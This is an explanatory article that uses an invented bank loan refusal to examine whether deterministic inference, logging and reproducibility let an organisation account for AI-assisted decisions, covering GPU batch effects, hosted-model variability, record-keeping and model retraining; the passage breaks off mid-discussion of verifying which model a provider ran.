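# Determinism and auditability in AI pipelines: what reproducible outputs and logs reveal about a decision

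## The claim, and a loan decision to test it on

Lenders, insurers, hospitals and public bodies use statistical models and, increasingly, large language models to help make decisions such as who gets credit, which claims look fraudulent and whether a device's paperwork meets the regulations. The people affected can challenge these decisions, and auditors and regulators can examine them, so an organisation that relies on a model needs a way to account for what happened. One common proposal is to make the system deterministic, meaning that the same declared inputs and settings always produce the same output, and to keep a log, which is a retained record of the events in each run. Many engineers and compliance teams believe that an organisation that does both can account for any decision the system produces.

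Accountability is a relation between people in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Determinism and logging are properties of a technical system, so it takes an argument to connect them to accountability. That argument is easier to examine on a concrete case.

### An invented refusal

Someone applies to a bank for a loan and uploads a payslip. The application enters the bank's pipeline, the chain of steps from input data to decision, including all the code, models, rules, tools and people involved.

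| Stage | What does the work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Read the payslip | A large language model | Monthly income: 3,200 |
| Build features | Ordinary code | Numbers such as the loan repayment as a share of income |
| Score the applicant | A model trained on past loans | 0.58 |
| Decide | A fixed rule: decline anyone below 0.60 | Decline |
| Notify | A letter template | A refusal letter |

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the model rates repayment as more likely. This applicant scored 0.02 below the cut-off. No employee looked at the application before the letter went out, though employees chose the models, wrote the code and set the cut-off.

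This loan decision is unusual only in being fully automated. *Westpac plugs five AWS AI agents into core lending processes*, an iTnews article, reports that the Australian bank processes over 32,000 payslips a week. One AI agent extracts the payslip data and another verifies the details against bank policy. A banker then reviews the output and continues with the application.

### The terms

A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, software adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit example data, which for the scoring model are records of past borrowers who did or did not repay. Inference is using the trained model on new data, such as this application. The language model and the scoring model are learned components, meaning their behaviour came from training rather than from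 rules someone wrote. The feature code and the 0.60 cut-off are not learned.

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, defines tokens as units of text, which can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. If there are two candidates whose raw scores differ by one point, the leading one is picked about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and about 99% of the time at temperature 0.2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but this does not guarantee identical outputs. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, also found that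 several current commercial models reject or ignore the temperature setting. When the software draws at random, it uses a generator that starts from a number called the random seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a standard function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives, in practice, a different one. Two parties can therefore check that they hold the same payslip, or the same set of weights, by comparing hashes. Engineers use hashes in two ways that matter for the loan. They can hash the output of every stage, as Suzuki does in a pipeline for medical device documents, so that when two runs disagree, the first mismatched hash shows where they diverged. They can also chain log entries together by putting the hash of each entry into the next. Anyone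 who later alters an old entry then breaks every link after it, unless they also rewrite the rest of the chain. Matching hashes establish that two files are the same, but not that the 3,200 in both of them is the right income.

People draw the boundary of a "model" in different places. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the weights as part of the model, but treats the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any database the model consults as parts of the surrounding system. Two banks could therefore run the same language model with different instructions and read the same payslip differently. In April 2026, the US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), comes from the OCC, which regulates US national banks. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical,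 economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. The loan-scoring model fits that definition. The bare 0.60 rule probably doesn't, because the definition excludes deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind them. The payslip reader falls outside the guidance altogether, because the regulators excluded generative AI as novel and rapidly evolving.

### Who makes the claim, and why it appeals

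The strongest version of the claim for lending comes from Tetrate, a company that sells software for routing requests to AI models. Its undated post *Determinism + Transparency* describes a bank whose deterministic pipeline makes the yes-or-no credit decision itself. If a borrower challenges a refusal, Tetrate says, the bank can run the same process again and get the same result with the same explanation. Tetrate concedes that a deterministic model can still be wrong, and that even a fully documented one offers no causal explanation of a single output. It still concludes that determinism and transparency together are enough for the methods banks traditionally use to manage model risk.

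Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), writing from IBM's financial-services business, start from similar premises. *LLM Output Drift* says that a bank using language models for credit assessment must demonstrate to regulators that identical customer profiles produce identical decisions. They recommend temperature 0, fixed seeds, a fixed order for retrieved documents, and logs of every run. The claim that regulators demand identical outputs is their own reading. The later US guidance gives it little support, because it excludes generative AI and, according to the OCC, sets no enforceable standards.

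PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft rule on AI in the manufacture of medicines from an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, covers only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs. Manufacturers should not use other models, including large language models, in critical applications. Even for the models it covers, the draft also calls for independent test data, a review of the features behind each classification, and records of human review. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing the exclusion of language models after stakeholders in a consultation supported admitting them, so the exclusion may not last.

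Compliance checklists tend to begin with reproducibility. The first item on one from the software vendor Dittah is whether the system can produce the same output for the same input, on demand, months later. Identifiable versions and a tamper-evident log are further down the list.

The idea is appealing because it is true of much conventional software. Suppose the bank used no learned components and declined anyone with a monthly income below 3,500. The log would then read "income 3,200, minimum 3,500, declined." A second run would give the same answer, as would a clerk checking by hand. The log entry already contains the reason for the refusal, and whoever set the minimum can defend it or change it. *AI in banking*, by the banking software maker Backbase, says that if-then rules let one trace any decision back to its source data and the rule that triggered it. JurisTech's *Why Deterministic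 Agentic AI Is the Breakthrough Modern Banking Needs*, also a vendor's piece, extends the point to the scorecards many banks use to grade borrowers, where a grade changes only if the borrower's data change. Auditors have also had reason to trust such systems. Dittah cites guidance, from the body that oversees US audit firms, that treats fully automated controls as not subject to human failure.

According to *From Accuracy to Auditability*, a survey by researchers at Amazon (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), lenders historically relied on methods such as logistic regression for credit scoring, which were both deterministic and easy to interpret. In a logistic regression, each input has one weight, so a reader can see how much each input added to the score or took from it. Lenders then moved to more complex models to improve accuracy. The invented pipeline resembles the older systems in that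 its deciding step is an if-then rule comparing 0.58 with 0.60, but the 0.58 depends on two learned components.

### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the claim is an argument with two premises about engineering and three further steps.

1. The pipeline is deterministic.
2. The pipeline logs every step.
3. So the bank can re-run and trace any decision.
4. If the bank can trace a decision, it can explain and justify it.
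5. So there is someone whom others can hold to account for the decision.

Step 1 concerns determinism, specifically what has to stay the same for the payslip reader to return 3,200 again and whether the bank controls all of it. Step 2 depends on capture fidelity, meaning how faithfully the log records what ran. The log may omit events without showing that anything is missing.

Step 3 involves two abilities. Re-running the refusal requires reproducibility, which means that the bank or an outsider can re-create the result later from what the bank kept, possibly on other hardware and after the supplier has withdrawn the language model. Tracing the refusal requires traceability, which means that the bank can recover from its records the inputs, versions, steps and approvals behind it. A bank could have either ability without the other, because it might have complete records of a system that no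 longer runs, or a running system with no record of who approved the cut-off.

The argument depends most on step 4, which involves both explaining and justifying the refusal. Explaining it means saying what the 0.58 depended on and how it would have differed with different inputs. Justifying it means showing that declining this applicant was correct, or at least reasonable. The step raises questions about inspectability (whether the code, weights and intermediate values are all open to view, and what a reader can learn from them) and faithfulness (whether an explanation matches the computation that produced the score). It also raises the question of whether a hundred runs that all return 0.58 give anyone a reason to believe that score. Some designers try to make the step easier by confining the learned components inside fixed rules, so that less of the decision depends on them.

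Step 5 is about people and institutions rather than records. Its test is what courts, regulators and auditors require of the bank.

The argument treats determinism and logging as sufficient for accountability. Some of the people who value determinism most claim less. Zhou and colleagues define auditability as the ability to reconstruct and independently verify a decision after the fact. They say it requires reproducibility, which leaves open what else an audit needs. By reproducibility they mean that separate runs agree well enough to support the same decision, for instance by giving the same reasons for refusing credit, even if the wording varies. Suzuki recommends byte-for-byte repeatability as a strong condition that auditors can test, but adds that no regulation requires it and that it is not enough to validate a system. An objection that refutes the five-step argument may not refute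 these weaker claims.

### What people would ask about the refusal

The applicant wants to know whether the bank refused the loan because of income, existing debts, or something else, and what would have to change for the bank to approve it. The applicant may also doubt the facts, such as whether the payslip really shows 3,200, and will want a name or an office to complain to.

The lender's engineer, who receives the complaint, starts with different questions. The engineer asks which version of the language model read the payslip, with which instructions and settings, and which weights produced the 0.58. The engineer also asks whether a second run gives the same two numbers and, if not, which stage's output changed. tianpan.co's *Shipping AI in Regulated Industries* (2026) turns such questions into a test of whether engineers can say, for any decision the model made last Tuesday, exactly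 which version ran, on what data, with what output, at whose request, and why the output was correct. A system can record the first four as it runs, but the fifth requires a judgment about the output.

A regulator is likely to care less about this one applicant than about the bank's practice. It would probably ask whether the bank applied the 0.60 cut-off to this applicant as it did to everyone else, who approved the cut-off, what evidence there was that people who score below it tend not to repay, and who at the bank owns the decision. The trade publication TechTarget makes a related distinction between audit trails and decision trails. An audit trail shows what happened, when, who or what did it, and whether someone approved it. A decision trail must also show what evidence was available, what the AI did with it, what any human reviewer saw, which policy applied, and who owned the outcome.

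These questions overlap, and they come down to five:

- Which model ran?
- Did the bank apply its stated rule?
- Why was this the result?
- Was the result right?
- Who answers for it?

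## Determinism: when the same input gives the same output

Step 1 of the argument is that the bank's pipeline is deterministic. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an input. For the payslip reader, the bank would probably list the payslip image, the standing instructions, the temperature, the random seed and the version of the weights. The payslip reader is deterministic relative to that list if it returns 3,200 every time those inputs are the same. On a shared server it often isn't, because its output also depends on something that isn't on the list.

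*Detent* (2026), a paper on running language models repeatably, writes the full dependence as a formula:

$$y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)$$

The output y depends on the prompt x, the seed s, the model's code and weights M, and the deployment D. The deployment covers the serving software, the type of GPU (the parallel processors that run these models) and how several GPUs share the work. T is a set of values the operator fixes before the system goes live. B is the state of the batch, mainly which other requests the server is processing at the same time. *Detent* calls an output batch-invariant if changing B never changes y.

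A shared server can be deterministic even though each of its users sees varying answers, as Horace He explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), written for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Given exactly the same set of simultaneous requests, the server returns exactly the same outputs. But users cannot see or control each other's requests, so the answers each one gets vary for no visible reason.

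The operator could still call the system deterministic by counting B as an input, but to repeat the applicant's reading, the bank would have to reconstruct what other people were asking the model at that moment. Determinism helps the bank check a refusal only when it is defined over inputs the bank holds.

### Rounding and the order of addition

It may seem odd that strangers' requests could affect the reading of a payslip at all. The explanation starts with rounding.

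Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Each sum is rounded to fit, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010.

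Real formats keep more digits, but the effect remains. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero. A language model computes a huge number of such sums for every token it produces.

Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* that the arithmetic inside each operation mostly runs at 32 bits, or about seven significant digits. Each operation then rounds its result to 16 bits, which leaves between two and three digits in the common format. This final rounding caused most of the error in almost every operation they examined. It usually removes a discrepancy in the seventh digit, but it can also enlarge one. Rounded to three digits, 1.2349999 becomes 1.23 and 1.2350001 becomes 1.24.

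### Why parallel threads are mostly not to blame

Rounding explains why the order of addition matters, but not why the order would change between two runs. The usual explanation is that a GPU splits a sum among many cores working at once and adds their results in whatever order the cores finish. Some GPU programs do work this way, using an operation called an atomic add to add each core's part to a shared total as soon as it is ready.

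Thinking Machines Lab argues that atomic adds do not cause the variation in language-model inference. In its simplest test, multiplying the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave results that were identical to the last bit, even though many cores ran in parallel each time. Programmers mostly avoid atomic adds. There are usually enough separate sums that each core can compute whole ones, and when a program does split a sum across cores, it can combine the partial totals in a fixed order.

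*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the computation behind each token uses no atomic adds. Zhou and colleagues disagree, and attribute some of the variation to atomic operations in one widely used component. The usual explanation, that atomic adds cause the variation, is better supported for a different kind of model, the graph networks that banks use to look for fraud across linked accounts. The software for those networks commonly uses atomic adds to combine information from neighbouring accounts.

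The distinction affects how the bank's engineer should test. Because the finishing order of threads isn't the cause, having the system read the same payslip a hundred times on a quiet test server will probably produce a hundred identical answers. The engineer could then wrongly conclude that the busy production server behaves the same way. If thread order were the cause, two runs could disagree even on an idle machine.

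### How other requests change the order

Servers process requests in batches because a GPU is far more efficient with many requests than with one. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) describes how requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so its size changes continually. The GPU runs small programs called kernels, one for each type of operation, and the kernel libraries choose how to divide the work based on the batch size.

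Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a GPU that has two cores and a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum to keep both cores busy. One core computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive with it, each core has whole sums to compute, so one core adds a, b, c and d from left to right. Because each addition is rounded, the two results can differ in their last digits.

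Other customers' requests change how the GPU divides the applicant's sum, but their numbers never enter it. According to Thinking Machines Lab, servers running on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem, so changing the type of chip does not avoid it.

### From a last digit to a different text

Zhu and colleagues found that small numerical errors rarely change the output at temperature 0, because they are usually too small to close the gap between the two top-scoring tokens. Once the accumulated error passes a threshold, the rate of changed answers rises sharply.

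On a clean payslip, the correct digits would score far higher than the alternatives, and the model reading it would return 3,200 in any batch. On a smudged scan, 3,200 and 3,280 might score almost the same. Basic pay and total pay might also appear in neighbouring boxes, with little to indicate which one the bank wants. In those cases, a difference in the last digit of a raw score could determine which income reaches the scoring model.

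In longer outputs, one changed token affects what follows because the model generates each later token from the changed text. Gond and colleagues measured this effect by running 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, first one at a time and then under normal batching. They compared the two sets of 512-token answers. The first few hundred tokens typically matched exactly, but after the first mismatch, most pairs of answers differed again almost immediately.

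The best-known demonstration comes from Thinking Machines Lab. It gave Alibaba's large language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The other differences appeared later.

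### Fixing the order

Thinking Machines Lab proposed fixing this by writing kernels that add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Operations that handle each number separately need no change, but three types of operation involve long sums.

The first is normalisation, which rescales the list of numbers representing each token and must sum their squares to do it. The usual kernel gives each list to a single core, which keeps the order of addition fixed. When there are fewer lists than cores, a kernel built for speed would split each list among several cores, which changes that order. A batch-invariant kernel can leave some cores idle instead, which adds little time because small batches finish quickly anyway.

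Matrix multiplication is harder to make consistent across batch sizes. Each number in the result is a sum of products, and the kernel normally assigns blocks of results to different cores. With a small batch, the kernel can run faster by splitting each sum across cores, or by switching to a GPU instruction designed for smaller blocks, which may add in a different internal order. Using one configuration for every batch size fixes this, but in Thinking Machines Lab's test it was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues tested the lab's kernels with the matrix sizes of their own model and found that peak speed was 63% lower.

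Attention, which relates the current token to earlier ones, is the hardest operation to make batch-invariant. It sums over all the earlier tokens, and the order of addition can depend on how the server splits a request as well as on how many other requests it is processing. For instance, the server may have cached results for part of the prompt. A batch-invariant kernel has to arrange cached and new values consistently before it starts.

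It also has to split long sums, because a long text would otherwise be too slow to process. Ordinary kernels set the number of pieces according to the load and divide the text evenly, so 1,000 earlier tokens might become four pieces of 250 under one load and a different number of pieces under another. Keeping the piece size constant prevents this variation. With pieces of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always become three full pieces and one of 232.

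With these kernels in place, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical.

### What it costs

Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, on one GPU. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds in the ordinary mode and 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels. An improved attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving language models, have since adopted batch-invariant modes. Estimates of the cost now vary widely. The table converts the published results to a common measure, the time that the same work takes compared with the ordinary mode.

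| Measured by | Setup | Time compared with ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki | vLLM, one mid-sized model, eight requests at a time | 1.18 times |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Modified vLLM, Qwen-3-8B | 1.6 times |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM, three large models | Up to 3.8 times |

The researchers who made these measurements had opposing interests in the results. Gond's and Zhao's teams each proposed a faster alternative, while Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic document-assessment system. Suzuki's workload is the closest to the bank's, since the model read documents and wrote short judgments about them.

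Suzuki also ran the most direct test of whether batching is responsible. Eight senders sent 70 prompts to one server at the same time, and Suzuki repeated this five times with batch invariance on and five times with it off, changing nothing else. With it on, every output was identical across the repeats. With it off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the judgment itself (such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied") varied on 5. A separate test covered the software that reads scanned pages, which is similar to the payslip reader. With batch invariance off and 16 documents processed at once, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 scanned documents.

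Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues ran eleven simultaneous requests through SGLang, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. In the ordinary mode, the server produced 931 tokens per second. Switching on deterministic mode for that one request reduced the total to 415 tokens per second.

LLM-42 instead lets the server produce tokens in the ordinary fast way and then checks them. After every few dozen tokens, it runs the new tokens through the model again in a batch of fixed size, so that the order of addition in the check is always the same. If the tokens match, the server releases them. If they don't, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, and continues from there. It also replaces the cached intermediate values with those from the check, because small differences in the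 cache could affect later tokens even when the current ones match. More than half the requests profiled needed no correction. With one request in eleven marked as deterministic, the server produced 911 tokens per second.

Deterministic runs are off by default, and users can turn them on for individual requests. The bank would therefore have to request one when the payslip first arrives. If it did so only after a complaint, the result might not match the original reading.

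CoRun instead controls the batch size. The server processes each prompt on its own, then generates tokens in batches of a fixed size (256 in the experiments), filling any empty places with dummy entries. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result at any position in a fixed-size batch, so CoRun can keep using them and handle two exceptions separately. It also ties the random draws to each request, so seeded runs above temperature 0 also give the same output each time.

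CoRun processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The test of its determinism used only 32 prompts per model and at most 8 tokens per answer, but Zhao and colleagues compared the exact probability of each chosen token as well as the text. Matching text alone would be weak evidence, since outputs from ordinary servers often match for hundreds of tokens. Comparing probabilities should reveal numerical differences well before any token changes. CoRun is a poor fit for a server with little traffic, because with only one active request, filling the batch beyond 64 places made it slower than the batch-invariant kernels.

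*Detent* fixes in advance the values that determine which kernel runs, so the batch no longer affects the choice. It claims nearly normal speed. The operator still has to supply kernels that each add up a request's numbers in the same order regardless of the batch.

A bank may not need any of these systems. If Westpac's 32,000 payslips a week all came in during 40 working hours, one would arrive every 4.5 seconds. Suzuki's server took a median of 8.5 seconds per request, on documents that were mostly far longer than a payslip. A few servers, each handling one payslip at a time, might therefore keep up. Other requests would then have no part in the calculation, and the bank wouldn't need special kernels to achieve this.

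### Other hardware and other settings

All of this assumes a fixed deployment D. Zhao and colleagues say their guarantee does not extend to other GPU types, kernel versions, number formats or GPU counts.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the number of GPUs affects a model's output. They had three small models extract information from 100 synthetic reports of suspicious transactions at temperature 0. Ten runs on the same number of GPUs always gave identical outputs, but moving from one GPU to four changed the output for 15% to 18% of the reports, depending on the model. Nearly all the changes for one model were only in wording, while for the other two some of the meaning changed as well. Zhao and colleagues describe newer kernels that arrange the sums in the same way regardless of the number of GPUs.

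Suzuki moved an entire document-assessment pipeline to a different model of GPU and kept the software and settings the same. The judgment changed in 34 of 776 assessments. Some changed because earlier stages had selected different passages for the model to read. But the judgment also changed in 30 of the 650 assessments where the model received the same prompt. Eleven days later, a second machine with the new GPU exactly reproduced the results of the first, so each type of GPU gave consistent results.

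A software setting that limits how much prompt text the server processes in one step had a similar effect, even with batch invariance switched on. When Suzuki lowered this limit, the outputs stayed the same as long as the server handled one request at a time. With eight at once, about 120 of the 776 outputs changed, because the server divided long prompts differently depending on which other requests were waiting. vLLM still classes its batch-invariant mode as a beta feature.

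The bank would therefore have to record the type and number of GPUs and the serving settings, as well as the model version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports similar limits in the guidance for PyTorch, a software library that many of these systems use. With the right settings, even training can be repeatable on one platform and one release of PyTorch, but it does not generally guarantee identical results between ordinary processors and GPUs.

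Because large data centres mix several generations of GPU, Zhu and colleagues try to make rounding errors too small to change the chosen token, rather than making the arithmetic identical. Running everything at 32 bits does this, but makes each token take 4.2 to 13.1 times as long. Their system, HEAL, stores the values used in attention in a 16-bit format that wastes fewer bits. For matrix multiplication, it splits each input number into a 16-bit value and a remainder and multiplies both, which recovers most of the lost precision. HEAL adds 70% to 120% to the time per token, and its results on their test tasks were as repeatable as with full 32-bit arithmetic. The guarantee is weaker than batch invariance, because two tokens with close enough scores can still swap places.

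### What hosted providers offer

Many banks would rent the payslip reader from a provider instead of running it themselves. The provider then controls the deployment and the batch, and the bank can choose only the settings the provider accepts.

Suzuki tested seven commercial models in October 2026, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud platform. Each of the fourteen combinations received 70 prompts, five times a day on two days. None returned identical outputs for every prompt, and twelve returned different judgments on at least one. The table shows the first day's results through each developer's own service.

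| Model | Temperature 0 | Seed | Prompts with a changed judgment (of 70) | Prompts with any change (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-6-astra | Rejected | Accepted | 6 | 70 |
| OpenAI gpt-6-luna | Rejected | Accepted | 14 | 70 |
| Anthropic claude-opus-5-5 | Rejected | Not accepted | 11 | 70 |
| Anthropic claude-haiku-5-5 | Rejected | Not accepted | 13 | 70 |
| Anthropic claude-haiku-4-5 | Accepted | Not accepted | 4 | 31 |
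| Google gemini-3.8-flash | Ignored | Accepted | 0 | 14 |
| Google gemini-3.6-flash | Ignored | Accepted | 0 | 52 |

These results do not isolate the effect of batching, because models that do not allow temperature 0 choose their tokens partly at random, and an outsider cannot separate that randomness from the effects of the hardware. The results that show zero changes are also weak evidence of determinism. Suzuki calculates that five identical runs only rule out a chance of change above 45% per run.

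Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises identical outputs for identical inputs. Suzuki quotes OpenAI's guidance, which describes seeds as "best effort", and Anthropic's, which says that temperature 0 is not "fully deterministic". OpenAI's page dates from 2023 and is now archived. For both OpenAI models, the service accepted the same seed every time but still returned varying outputs for all 70 prompts.

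Cached work from an earlier request can be an undeclared input, and Google's service reports to users when it has reused such work. Suzuki compared pairs of same-day runs of gemini-3.6-flash on identical prompts. The outputs differed in 0.2% of pairs when neither run had used the cache, and in 99.8% when exactly one had. The judgment was the same in all of these pairs, but a bank comparing hashes of the outputs would have recorded a mismatch in nearly every pair where only one run had used the cache.

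Testing on a single day could also mislead the bank. Within each day, gemini-3.8-flash gave the same judgment in all five runs of each prompt. Between the two days, the judgment changed on one prompt through one route and on two prompts through the other, although the model name stayed the same. On this evidence, a bank that wants step 1 to be true of its payslip reader would have to run the model itself, which in practice means choosing one with published weights.

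## Reproducibility: rebuilding a past decision or a trained model

Engineers usually test determinism by comparing runs made minutes or days apart, but the applicant's complaint might not reach a court until two years after the refusal. By then the bank may have replaced its GPUs and updated its software, and the supplier may have withdrawn the language model that read the payslip. Step 3 of the argument assumes that the bank can still re-run the decision, which depends on what it kept.

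People use the word "reproducible" for four activities, which need different materials and establish different things.

| Activity | What it needs | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a run at once | The live system | The system is deterministic under present conditions |
| Re-running a past decision | Everything that affected the original run | The recorded system turns the recorded inputs into the recorded output |
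| Retraining the model | The training data, code, random draws, software and hardware | The weights came from the declared data and procedure |
| Confirming a finding with new data | New cases with known outcomes | The finding holds beyond the data that first suggested it |

The bank could get identical results when it repeats the run, re-runs it two years later and retrains the scoring model, even if people who score below 0.60 repay as often as everyone else. Only data on who repaid can show whether they do. Another lender could also confirm from its own loans that a high repayment share predicts default, without re-running any part of the bank's system.

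A reproducible result can still depend on how the data was divided. Zhou and colleagues compared three types of graph network for spotting illicit Bitcoin transactions, using ten different divisions of the same data into training and test cases. One type did best on seven of the divisions, but not on the other three. A bank that tried only one division could reproduce its result exactly for years and still have picked a model that does worse than another type on a different division.

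Exact repetition can expose a false finding. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that uses language models to look for hazards in engineered systems. In early exploratory work, the tool's coverage of a list of safety principles seemed to jump to 100%. They reported that the jump disappeared when they repeated the work with deterministic settings.

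### What the bank has to keep

To re-run the refusal after two years, the bank needs:

- the weights of both learned components, in the number format they ran in
- the full prompt, including the payslip image, the standing instructions and any text the software added
- the code that builds the features, applies the cut-off and fills in the letter
- the exact versions of the libraries and GPU drivers
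- the type and number of GPUs, and the serving settings
- any documents the system retrieved, such as a policy page on whether overtime counts as income
- the responses of any outside tools or databases
- the settings actually sent to each model, including the seed.

The last item can differ from the bank's configuration file. The file might specify temperature 0, but the provider might ignore that setting or software in between might remove it. The bank should therefore record each request as it left its systems.

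Tetteh and colleagues' tool does much of this automatically. For every run, it writes a manifest, a file that lists the tool's version, the model, the temperature, the seed, the full command and hashes of the instructions and the input. For every call to a model, it also adds a line to a log with the time, the seed, the number of tokens, any error and hashes of the prompt and response. By default the tool stores only hashes of the prompts and responses, to avoid holding sensitive text. Comparing the hashes is enough to detect that someone changed the instructions between runs, but the bank can't recover a payslip from its hash, so it has to keep the payslip itself, with whatever protection two years of storing people's financial records requires.

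The hardware may be the hardest item to preserve. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that makes a language model's output repeatable to the last bit on one type of GPU. In the company's own test, two machines with NVIDIA's H100 processed 1,000 prompts, and every result matched across 10,000 runs. No results matched between an H100 and the older A100. The test compared hashes that covered the raw scores as well as the text, and the scores differed by only about 0.0000001, so much of the text may well have been identical. A bank that keeps one combined hash would record a mismatch even when both machines returned the same figure, such as 3,200. Hashing the text separately would avoid this.

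Zhou and colleagues say that storing such complete snapshots for every decision at a large institution is still an open engineering problem. The bank can avoid much of the storage by keeping one copy of each version of the weights, code and libraries, since thousands of decisions share them. The payslip, the retrieved text and the outside responses are specific to each case.

### When the original can no longer run

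If the bank rented its payslip reader, it never had the weights. Hatta points out that the vendor can change a hosted model or withdraw the service. After that, the bank cannot re-run the reading, however good its records are. It can run the payslip through the successor model, but this only shows the successor's output.

A live database causes the same problem. If the feature code also queried a credit bureau for the applicant's existing debts, the same query two years later would return the debts as of that later date. The bank needs either a copy of the original response or a database that can return records as they stood on a past date.

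Records of past inputs and outputs are still very useful without the model. Anyone can compare the payslip image with the recorded 3,200 to see whether the reading was right, which a re-run would not show. The bank can also run the remaining stages on the recorded 3,200, in place of the retired model's output, to check that they lead to 0.58 and a refusal. An auditor could draw a few hundred payslips from the archive and count the misreadings.

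The bank can no longer run new tests on the old model, so it can't find out whether the model would have returned 3,200 a second time or what it would have returned for a sharper scan.

### Retraining the model

Retraining a model checks where its weights came from. An auditor might want evidence that the scoring model learned from the loans the bank says it used, and that nobody removed inconvenient ones before training.

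Training adjusts the weights many times, using a few of the examples at each step. Random draws set the initial weights and the order of the examples, and some methods also switch off random parts of the network at each step. In a large run, many GPUs share the work, and the order they combine their results in can vary, which changes the rounding. Each adjustment starts from the weights the previous one left, so a tiny early difference affects everything after it. Hatta adds that the seed alone doesn't determine which random numbers the run uses, because that also depends on how the software schedules work across machines.

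Exact retraining is difficult but possible. Hatta cites Chen and colleagues (2022), who recorded the random draws during training, replayed them, and patched the operations that varied between runs. They reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly.

Fixing the seed makes training repeatable, but the choice of seed is still arbitrary. In Zhou and colleagues' Bitcoin experiment, 23% to 30% of transactions changed label across 50 seeds, depending on the type of network. The network that ran deterministically had the highest rate. Those were fraud models, so the figures don't carry over to credit scores, but the seed could matter for an applicant 0.02 below a cut-off. If the bank always retrains with seed 42, it may give that applicant 0.58 every time, though seed 43 might have given 0.61.

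Hatta's proposal for models borrows from reproducible builds, a practice in open-source software. A build converts source code that people can read into a program that a computer can run. It is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets an identical program, bit for bit. Publishing the source doesn't protect users if an attacker has tampered with the machine that does the conversion, so projects such as Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, adopted the practice to let independent rebuilds expose the tampering.

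For models, Hatta sets out seven requirements. Two concern systems that modify themselves. The other five would apply to the bank's models:

- The developer lists every input to training, including the exact data and not just a description of it.
- Training gives identical weights from those inputs or, where that is infeasible, weights within a tolerance that the developer states along with the test for it.
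- The release names the hardware it depends on, or includes software that removes the dependence.
- Independent bodies retrain or re-run models and publish hashes of the results.
- The demands stay affordable, for instance by starting with small models and letting checkers rebuild only parts of a long training run.

Existing standards for open-source AI require less than exact reproduction. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition requires the code, the weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. As Hatta notes, substantially equivalent data will not give identical weights. The definition doesn't require the training data itself because developers often can't legally redistribute it. A bank's records of past borrowers raise the same problem, so an auditor would have to retrain the scoring model inside the bank.

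The scoring model is probably small enough for the bank to rebuild. The bank couldn't rebuild the payslip reader, even if its weights are public, because it doesn't have the training data and couldn't afford the computing. Hatta concedes that demanding full reproducibility of the largest models is unrealistic at 2026 prices.

### Checking which model produced an output

A bank that rents its payslip reader also has to trust that the provider ran the model it named. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) gives two reasons for doubt. When the developer Moonshot AI compared companies serving its model Kimi K2, some had only a 61% to 72% match with the reference version on coarse measures of tool use. Anthropic disclosed that a bug that often stopped its service from choosing the most likely token had gone unnoticed for weeks. A provider may also have a motive to cheat, because it can save money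 by quantizing the model (storing its numbers with fewer bits).

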